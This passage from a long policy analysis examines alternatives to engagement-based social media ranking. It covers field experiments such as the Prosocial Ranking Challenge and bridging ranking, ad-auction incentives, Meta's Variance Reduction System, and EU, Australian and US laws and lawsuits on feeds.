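The two versions of the paper report different effects on engagement. The 2024 version reports no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. *Science* published a revised version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to ScienceBlog's account of the revised version, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, though they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw. It is therefore safer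 to assume that showing fewer hostile posts slightly reduces time spent.

A platform might reduce that loss by replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones instead of moving the hostile ones down the feed. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

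In the Bluesky experiment, William Brady's team gave some participants a "diversified extremity" feed. Northwestern University says this feed moved very frequent posters down, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive dialogue more likely. But Kellogg Insight says it didn't moderate content and only made the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies less prominent.

Participants with this feed saw less toxic and outraged content than those with the engagement feed, both before and after the election. If the formula penalised toxic posts directly, some of this reduction was by design. If it only penalised certain accounts, the reduction is evidence that a few accounts are responsible for much of this content.

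People with the redesigned feed also judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Brady says people didn't leave the feed out of boredom. But the chronological feed also gave people a good experience and less contentious content, so the study is better evidence against engagement ranking than for this particular replacement. Bluesky had no advertising income to lose in the experiment, and people who report enjoying an app more don't necessarily spend more time in it.

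X already reduces the score of each additional post by the same author, but only within one person's feed. An account that appears once in each of a million feeds keeps its full score in all of them.

### Rewarding approval across opposed groups

*Bridging-based ranking* promotes posts that people on opposing sides approve of. Suppose a joke about a conservative politician would get likes from 12 per cent of left-leaning readers and 2 per cent of right-leaning readers, while a post about a new hospital would get likes from 6 per cent of each group. If the groups are the same size, ranking by expected likes puts the joke first, by 7 per cent to 6. Ranking by the lower of the two groups' rates puts the hospital post first, by 6 per cent to 2.

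The largest field test of alternatives to engagement ranking is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition for which researchers submitted new ranking designs. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three winning designs and two that the organisers added. A browser extension changed people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds on their computers for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group with unchanged feeds.

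| Design | What the extension did | Affective polarisation | Estimated time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change | Up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | **−0.042 SD** | Up |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | No significant change | Up |
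| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | No significant change | **Down** |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15 per cent of the feed | **−0.044 SD** | Up |

Taken together, the five designs reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past only about 1 per cent of the population. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1-degree change in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5-degree reduction came from people feeling less warmly towards their own.

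The result is also less secure than the size of the experiment suggests. Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten main outcomes. If the feeds had affected none of them, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one result as strong as the one for polarisation, assuming the outcomes are independent. Short surveys inside the feeds showed no effects. In the result's favour, all five designs moved polarisation in the same direction, and people's general trust in others rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side and well-being did not change significantly. Knowledge of the news did not either, even among people whose feeds included extra news.

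Diverse Approval, the design closest to the hospital example, had no significant effect on polarisation. The designs that did have a significant effect either added news or ranked outrage lower. These results give the idea of ranking by approval across groups less support than the word "bridging" in the paper's abstract implies. They don't show that the idea fails, because the experiment couldn't reliably tell the five designs' effects apart.

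A smaller experiment also had mixed results. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that a bridging ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives only "in some cases". A separate ranking, which the researchers call an intelligence algorithm, made participants' factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking did.

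### Requiring replies before likes count

Li and Gao keep X's predictions and weights but change how the formula adds them up. Their rule, an engagement gate, multiplies the usual score by a number between 0 and 1:

*gated score* = *usual score* × 1/(1 + e^−(*R* − θ)/*c*)

Here *R* is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is the threshold at which a post keeps half its score, and *c* sets how sharply the share it keeps rises as *R* passes θ. A post that people are likely to repost but not discuss keeps much less than half.

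In their simulation of election posts from 2024, a threshold of 1 reduced the share of exposure going to low-credibility sources by 5 per cent, and a threshold of 2 reduced it by 8 per cent. Mainstream outlets' share rose. Expected engagement per showing rose by 17 per cent at a threshold of 1, because the model had predicted more reactions to the posts that moved up.

The gate's drawbacks are small partly because it changes little in the part of the ranking that people look at. The top tenth of posts was the same with and without it, as was at least 98 per cent of the top fifth. The reordering happened in the middle of the ranking, which many users never reach.

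The gate also doesn't detect falsehoods. Among 400 posts that a language model had rated, it moved misleading ones down slightly less than others. Li and Gao found the same tendency in 851 posts that X's users had annotated with fact-checking notes. When they added a text classifier with a small weight, misleading posts fell further, but the classifier was a proof of concept trained on the same 400 posts.

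The gate could make the problem of hostile posts worse. In the earlier example with Twitter's 2023 weights, *R* is 0.068 for the calm post and 0.405 for the hostile one. With θ at 0.2 and *c* at 0.1, the calm post keeps 21 per cent of its score and the hostile one keeps 89 per cent, which increases the hostile post's lead from a factor of three to a factor of thirteen.

### What calmer feeds cost a platform

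None of these tests measured revenue. The closest substitute is time spent on the platform, which the Prosocial Ranking Challenge recorded minute by minute. Across the five designs, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The challenge's paper *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that the reason for the difference between platforms is unknown. Measured by time spent, the title's claim holds for X but not for Facebook. People who disliked the new feed could also have switched to their phones, where the extension did not change the feed.

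Users' reports of good experiences on the platforms fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations, which was more than polarisation fell. Most of the drop came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064), both of which inserted posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones had no significant effect on experience, which makes it the best compromise of the five. Prosocial Ranking Challenge adds that the designs never went through the user testing that a company would do before a launch.

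Platforms' disclosures show that ranking by predicted engagement alone isn't the best choice even for the platforms themselves. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that engagement ranking raises retention, but that adding measures of quality and predicted survey answers raises it further. They also report that reactions from a varied set of people are a useful sign of quality, which is close to the idea behind bridging. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time fits this pattern. So does a change Meta's analysts described in 2022, in which sending fewer notifications reduced visits at first, but over about a year, use of the app recovered and then rose.

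A platform can miss such gains if it tests changes for only a week or two. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take around three months to adjust to a new ranking. A two-week test would record the immediate loss of clicks and end before any improvement in retention appeared.

Platforms may recover the cost of adding quality signals to a ranking, but probably not the cost of dropping prediction altogether. When a chronological feed replaced a ranked one on Facebook, people spent about a fifth less time there. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people on X from a chronological feed to a ranked one raised their engagement.

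### Who decides, and who will game it

Critics rightly object that every one of these designs builds in somebody's judgement. "Opposition to bipartisanship" is one of the eight things Piccardi and colleagues looked for, and people can have good reasons to oppose a particular compromise. Counting biased views of political facts requires someone to decide what the facts are. A classifier that demotes moral outrage will demote some posts by people who are right to be outraged. Stray and colleagues say they want conflict to become constructive, not to disappear, but software that scores single posts can't easily distinguish constructive conflict from destructive conflict.

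The objection also applies to engagement ranking. Twitter chose to give a reply the weight of 27 likes, and X later reduced that to ten. Those were judgements about what people should see, although expressing them as engagement weights hides this. It is more useful to ask who makes the judgement, whether outsiders can read it, and whether users can refuse it. Letting users set the values is the best option for allowing refusal, but the worst if the aim is to expose people to views they would rather avoid.

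Gaming is a more practical worry, and it is already common. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* and found that 32 had deliberately reacted, or held back from reacting, to influence what other people saw. Some users do this in campaigns to help creators they believe the platform is suppressing.

Such campaigns can even improve a feed. Fedorova and colleagues model a system that learns the tastes of the majority but not those of a minority. If enough mainstream users boost an item that the minority likes, the system starts to detect the minority's tastes and gives them better recommendations. Too much boosting has the opposite effect, because the system begins to classify the boosters as members of the minority. In a simulation using data on readers of young-adult books, recommendations for the targeted readers improved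 and overall accuracy barely changed. The same method could also be used for harmful causes.

Ranking designs differ in what it takes to game them. If a feed ranks posts by the lower of two sides' approval rates, extra likes from one side don't help once its rate is the higher of the two. To raise the score further, a faction would need accounts that convincingly pass as its opponents. Li and Gao argue that replies are harder to fake than likes, but language models have made plausible replies easy to produce. Classifiers can also be gamed, because writers can learn to phrase attacks in the language of curiosity and compassion.

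What people post to game a ranking rule also matters. Writers who want replies have a reason to start arguments, while those who want approval from both sides have a reason to sound reasonable to both. This may lead to bland or insincere posts, but is less likely to lead to abuse. Stray and colleagues expect this effect on creators to make their designs work better on a whole platform than in an experiment, but nobody has tested that yet. Several of them are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let Bluesky users choose feeds of this kind.

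### Changing what ads compete on

Nobody has published a similar experiment testing whether alternatives to engagement ranking make ads less provocative.

Advertisers can adopt one alternative without waiting for the platform to change its ranking, by asking it to optimise for purchases instead of clicks. This made the plain lamp ad win in the earlier auction example, but it still rewards ads that mislead people into buying. A shop could also report refunds and repeat orders, so that the bidding software favours ads whose buyers keep the product and order again. Suppose the provocative ad has improved and both ads now bring one sale per thousand impressions, but 40 per cent of the provocative ad's buyers return the lamp and only 5 per cent of the plain ad's do. If each lamp that a customer keeps is worth $20, a thousand impressions are worth $19 for the plain ad and $12 for the provocative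 one. However, a refund may arrive a month after the click, and until then the software's bids are based on guesses.

In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), the Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang measured how people who had seen poor search ads became less likely to click on later ones. Google used the findings to halve the number of ads on mobile searches, and the researchers estimated that people's better response to ads would eventually more than make up for the lost revenue. This is good evidence that a platform can profit from restraint in showing ads. But the study concerns search, where people have asked for something, and it covers the number and relevance of ads, not their tone.

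Stronger quality penalties would act more directly. A fixed penalty in dollars matters less when bids rise, but multiplying an ad's value by a quality factor avoids this. In the earlier example of an auction for clicks, the provocative ad was worth $15 and the plain one $5. Multiplying the provocative ad's value by any factor below a third would make the plain ad win, whether the shops both bid 50 cents or $50. Choosing the factor is hard because hides and reports miss some of the anger an ad causes.

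Verifying advertisers' identities addresses fraud, but it doesn't stop a real company from running an inflammatory ad under its own name. Internal documents that Reuters described in December 2025 suggest why Meta hadn't verified all its advertisers. The company put the cost at about $2 billion, and staff thought that blocking unverified advertisers could lose it up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue. Verification in one country can also move the problem to others. After Taiwan required it, some of the ads that Meta blocked there reached people in other markets.

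### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In 2022 Meta settled a case in which the US Justice Department accused it of discriminating in the delivery of housing ads. As part of the settlement, it built the *Variance Reduction System*, a constraint on ad delivery that has been used at scale. Meta introduced the system for housing ads in January 2023 and agreed to extend it to ads for jobs and credit.

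The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. Suppose an advertiser offers flats to every adult in a city, and half of the eligible users are women. If only 35 per cent of the ad's early impressions go to women, the system adjusts how strongly the ad competes in later auctions so that women receive more of them. It keeps measuring and adjusting as the campaign runs.

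Meta doesn't ask American users for their race, so the system estimates it from surnames and postcodes. The system works with totals for each ad, and Meta adds random noise to these so that nobody can infer an individual's details. The Justice Department announced targets for Meta to meet by the end of 2023. The gap had to be 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of the housing ads covered when measured by sex, and for 81 per cent when measured by estimated race or ethnicity.

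Meta kept its auction and its predictions, but added a target unrelated to clicks or revenue and accepted outside checks on whether it met that target. This is evidence against the claim that a platform can't control what its delivery system learns to do.

But the constraint applies only in the United States and only to a few kinds of ad. It uses the advertiser's chosen audience as its standard, so it can't correct an audience that was skewed to begin with. It also counts impressions rather than people, so showing the same ad five times to one woman closes the gap as much as showing it once to each of five women.

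Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside in 2025 by buying ads. They found that it reduced the skew, but that Meta had passed the cost on to advertisers, who paid more for each person they reached. The researchers also demonstrated another way of balancing delivery that reached more people at a lower cost. Court supervision of the settlement was due to end in June 2026, and the settlement set no targets beyond that date.

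A similar controller could in principle limit how much more often a platform shows an alarming version of an ad than a calm version of the same message. It would need a count of alarming impressions, just as the existing system uses a count of impressions by sex. To produce that count, the platform would have to decide which ads are alarming, and an advertiser publicising flood warnings or cancer tests would have reason to dispute the label.

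## Laws on ranked feeds and ad delivery

Meta built its system for balancing the delivery of housing ads because a legal settlement set numerical targets. Few laws on feeds set such targets. Some laws require platforms to look for harm and reduce it, and others let users, or the parents of young users, turn off personalised ranking.

### The duty to find and reduce risks

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, to children and to people's mental well-being. Each platform has to consider how its ranking and ad systems contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, and lists changes to ranking as one option.

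Neither article specifies what a platform should maximise. A platform could keep counting a reply as 27 likes if it persuaded the European Commission that it had dealt with the consequences. The platforms write the risk reports themselves, so a company that profits from engagement ranking is the first to judge whether the ranking is harmful.

The Commission disputed some of those judgements in 2026. In February it provisionally found that TikTok's endless stream of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July it reached a similar finding about Instagram and Facebook. It had investigated their infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of these features (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds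 the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented" (Verfassungsblog, *Press-Release Governance*, 2026).

The European Commission's later finding against TikTok, on 6 November, covers ranking in more detail. The more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the "For You" feed recommends, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026). Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give explicit preferences more weight and to stop relying on viewing time. The Commission considers the existing "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok called the findings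 "fundamentally inaccurate". All these findings are preliminary, and a final decision against either company could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its annual revenue.

Dropping viewing time as a ranking signal could backfire, depending on what replaces it. If TikTok relied more on comments, it might promote videos that condemn people. Likes and survey answers are closer to explicit preferences, but Milli and colleagues found in a simulation that a feed built on survey answers can be more one-sided.

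These cases are mainly about compulsive use and mental health, so the studies of outrage are only indirectly relevant. The mathematical model of "moreish" posts is more relevant, since infinite scroll and autoplay make it easier to keep scrolling or watching after losing interest. The Commission's investigation of X relates more closely to provocative content. In January 2026 the Commission extended it to cover X's move to a Grok-based recommender.

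Enforcement is slow. The Meta investigation began in May 2024, and the July 2026 finding does not itself impose a penalty (PPC Land, 2026). Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, argues for binding design rules instead of quick fixes to one platform at a time. Verfassungsblog calls the legal basis for the Meta finding contestable. The DSA doesn't mention infinite scroll, so the Commission has to derive a specific design requirement from a general duty to reduce risk. A binding rule would make that step unnecessary but would be harder to change if the required design turned out badly.

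### The EU's feed without profiling

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommendations use and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them from the feed itself. A list of criteria is far less informative than the weights X published in August, and even with those weights, the predicted reactions were still unknown.

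Article 38 also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's interests or behaviour. This version doesn't have to be a chronological feed. TikTok said in 2023 that its European feed without personalisation would show popular local and global videos, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. Ranking by popularity still favours posts that get the most reactions, but it gives everybody in the same place similar results.

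The option of a feed without profiling also has little effect if the app keeps switching it off. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court of first instance ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep their choice of such a feed, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps went back to the ranked feed.

Even a setting that stays on has little effect if few people use it. Suppose hostile posts make up 6 per cent of the ranked feed and 4 per cent of the alternative. If 5 per cent of users switch to the alternative, the average share falls only to 5.9 per cent. If everyone starts with the alternative and 70 per cent keep it, the average falls to 4.6 per cent. In the second case, publishers would also have much more reason to change what they write, because most of their readers would no longer be using the ranked feed.

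### Australia's choice of default

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The plan in *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) requires social media platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether the app opens with personalised recommendations or with posts from the friends and creators they follow.

The communications minister, Anika Wells, said ranked feeds would not become opt-in by default, according to The Nightly's *Social media laws*. Some coverage had described the change as a move to chronological feeds by default, including Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* in September 2026. The announced choice also doesn't settle how a platform orders posts from followed accounts, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*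 (2026). If the final rules allow it, a platform could remove strangers' posts and still put the most provocative posts from followed accounts first.

No Australian has this choice yet. The government announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty and is consulting on rules for which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. Those rules matter because platforms have a commercial reason to steer people towards ranked feeds. Hutchinson notes that Meta and others have repeatedly said engagement falls when people get a chronological feed.

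Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred ranking to be off by default. An academic in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* objects that "a toggle most people will never find is not a real control". A compulsory pop-up is harder to miss than a toggle. When Apple made iPhone apps ask permission to track people in 2021, many refused, although few had gone looking for the older privacy setting. Much will depend on what happens to people who close the pop-up without answering. They will presumably keep their ranked feeds, since these won't be opt-in.

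The evidence moderately supports this kind of choice. A chronological feed of followed accounts removes ranking by predicted reactions. In studies, chronological feeds were less hostile than ranked ones, but Facebook's also had more posts from untrustworthy sources. A limit on posts per author would keep frequent posters from filling the feed, and the announced choice does not rule this out.

New users may gain more than existing ones from the option to turn ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched off X's ranking didn't unfollow the conservative activists in their feeds. Ranking may have led them to those accounts, which someone who starts with a feed of chosen accounts never picks up. For existing users, a platform might need to list the accounts they followed through recommendations so they could review them.

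The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a September draft, would make online services assess foreseeable risks every year and before any change that could create new ones. If Parliament kept that wording, a company that adjusts its ranking as often as X does might have to write many assessments. The draft duty was narrower than the EU's. According to UTS (2026), it was unlikely to cover risks to democracy or free expression, so a feed that made political opponents dislike each other more might not breach it.

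### Personalised feeds for minors

New York and California have gone beyond requiring platforms to offer a choice of feed, but only for people under 18. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bans "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. California passed a similar law, SB 976, later that year. Australia bars under-16s from major social media platforms, and the Australian Government's *Updates to social media minimum age rules* defines those platforms partly by whether they have recommendation systems tied to an account.

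These state laws define an "addictive" feed as one that selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device. Engagement is not part of the definition. The table compares what each rule removes with what it may leave in place.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it removes | What a platform may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 38 | Users of the largest platforms who choose it | Profiling | Rank by general popularity |
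| Australia's feed choice | Social media users over 16 who choose it | Recommended accounts in the default feed | Possibly rank posts from followed accounts |
| New York and California | Minors without parental consent | Ordering based on the user's data | Rank by general popularity |

A platform could therefore comply with the state laws by showing every teenager the posts with the most comments. That would end the problem the Commission described at TikTok, where a teenager's own reactions bring more of the same, but it might not make the feed any less provocative. In a test by D'Ignazi and colleagues, a single list led people to fewer extreme articles than separate lists that also rewarded likes and shares, but the single list counted only clicks, not comments.

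New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney-general completes the detailed rules, which she proposed in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law in court, arguing that it violated the right to free speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the feed restrictions as a whole, holding that whether a particular feed expresses the platform's own message depends on how that feed works. Meta, Google and TikTok each brought a separate challenge two months later. From 1 January 2027, California's law requires platforms to take steps to establish users' ages instead of acting only when they know someone is a minor.

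Parental consent is a weak point in both laws for the same reason that opt-outs are: teenagers who want the ranked feed have a reason to keep asking for it, and a parent's consent restores it in full. Most experiments on ranked feeds studied adults, so they provide little direct evidence of how much either law would help teenagers.

### Political and fraudulent ads

Turning off a ranked feed doesn't turn off ad delivery. According to Macquarie University, a person who opts out is still profiled, and the profile can help to select ads. The DSA bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, and from showing anyone ads based on profiling with sensitive data such as political opinions or religion.

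Most of the EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It requires each political ad to carry a label that identifies its sponsor and the election or law it concerns, and links to details of what it cost. Advertisers and platforms can use personal data to target political ads online only if people gave them that data and explicitly agreed to its use for this purpose. The regulation also covers "ad-delivery techniques", meaning automated optimisation that decides who sees an ad.

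That last provision closes a gap in rules on targeting alone, which would not have covered the skew that Ali and colleagues found between Sanders and Trump ads with the same target audience.

But Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU instead of complying. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024 and Meta followed in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and the work involved. The direct loss to voters may be small, since removing political ads from Facebook feeds before the 2020 US election had no significant effect on what people knew or whether they voted. Parties lose more, because ads let them pay to reach people who don't follow them. Without ads they depend on the feed, and Spanish parties once told Facebook that harsh attacks worked best there. A law meant to make political advertising more transparent may therefore have given parties more reason to post such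 attacks, though nobody has measured whether they responded that way.

The withdrawal also ends the supply of new data for studies like the one of the 2021 German election, which relied on Meta's records of political ads.

For scam ads, the main question is who bears the cost. The Commission's preliminary finding against Meta in December 2026 relies on the general duties in the DSA. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on payment rules that would make a platform repay banks for compensating fraud victims if it knew about the scam and left it up. If a scam ad earns a platform $1,000 and costs its victims $20,000, covering even a tenth of the losses would leave the platform $1,000 worse off for having run the ad. This liability is a stronger incentive than a higher auction price, which the platform collects. However, it begins only after someone reports the scam, when most of a short campaign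 may already be over.

### Lawsuits over ranking

Plaintiffs in the United States have sued platforms over the effects of their ranking. The main obstacle to these suits is Section 230, a 1996 provision that bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Courts disagree about whether it also protects a platform's decision to recommend a post.

In August 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a lawsuit to proceed over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had copied a "blackout challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. It reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't cover it. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in a case brought by the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. She argued that Facebook's ranking promoted divisive posts to increase engagement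 and had helped to radicalise the gunman. The court held that arranging posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred her claim.

Plaintiffs who get past Section 230 by arguing that a recommendation is the platform's own speech then face a First Amendment defence. Many lawyers therefore now sue over design features, such as infinite scroll and notifications, instead of particular posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to the plaintiff, a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. The jurors were not supposed to blame the companies for the content she had seen, so the verdict doesn't establish that anyone is liable for promoting hostile or distressing posts.

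That same month a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer-protection law. That case mostly concerned Meta's public statements about children's safety and sexual exploitation on its apps. Jury verdicts don't bind other courts, and Meta disputed both.

The two verdicts give companies a reason to change autoplay or warn parents, but not necessarily to change the weight their ranking systems give to a reply. A plaintiff challenging that weight would have to show that it harmed a particular person. But the experiments on feeds measure average effects, and most of the effects on attitudes are small. Australia's new law also lets users sue platforms (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*), and they may well have the same difficulty proving cause.

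### Whether design rules restrict speech

Opponents of these laws say they will lead to censorship. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) quotes the Australian opposition leader, Angus Taylor, who called the Digital Duty of Care "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it. The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to remove lawful posts. The maximum fine for a breach is A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company might remove a borderline post rather than risk that fine, since it loses little by doing so.

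Supporters reply that a law can regulate the design of a feed without regulating what people say in it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the feed choice "is not about giving government control". This is a good answer for that part of the law, because a rule that lets people opt out of personalised recommendations applies equally to socialist and conservative posts and doesn't require anyone to take anything down.

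The rest of the Act is harder to defend against the objection that it requires judging opinions. The September draft listed kinds of content that services must protect children from, including material that promotes "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality", and let the minister add others after taking advice from the online safety regulator. Deciding whether material belongs in that category means judging the opinions it expresses. If a government required a classifier that demotes hostile political posts, like the one Piccardi and colleagues tested, it would raise the same objection.

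Design rules can also affect political groups unevenly. In 2023, X's ranked feed contained a slightly larger share of conservative posts than its chronological feed, so a law that moved people to the chronological feed would have reduced conservatives' reach somewhat. Politicians will therefore have partisan reasons to support or oppose such a law. This effect doesn't make the law biased, because the ranked feed is no more neutral as a baseline than the chronological one.

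In the United States, whether the First Amendment protects a feed's ranking depends partly on how the feed works. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and arranging posts by a platform's own standards is protected expression. It left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A company that ranked purely by predicted engagement might therefore have less protection than one that also demoted insults because it disapproved of them. Courts will have trouble separating the two, because real feeds do both and companies choose the weights used in ranking.

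Courts can block a rule as a restriction on speech even if it is called a design rule. In the California case, the Ninth Circuit let the limits on personalised feeds stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. The court treated the counts as speech and thought California could have protected children while restricting less speech.
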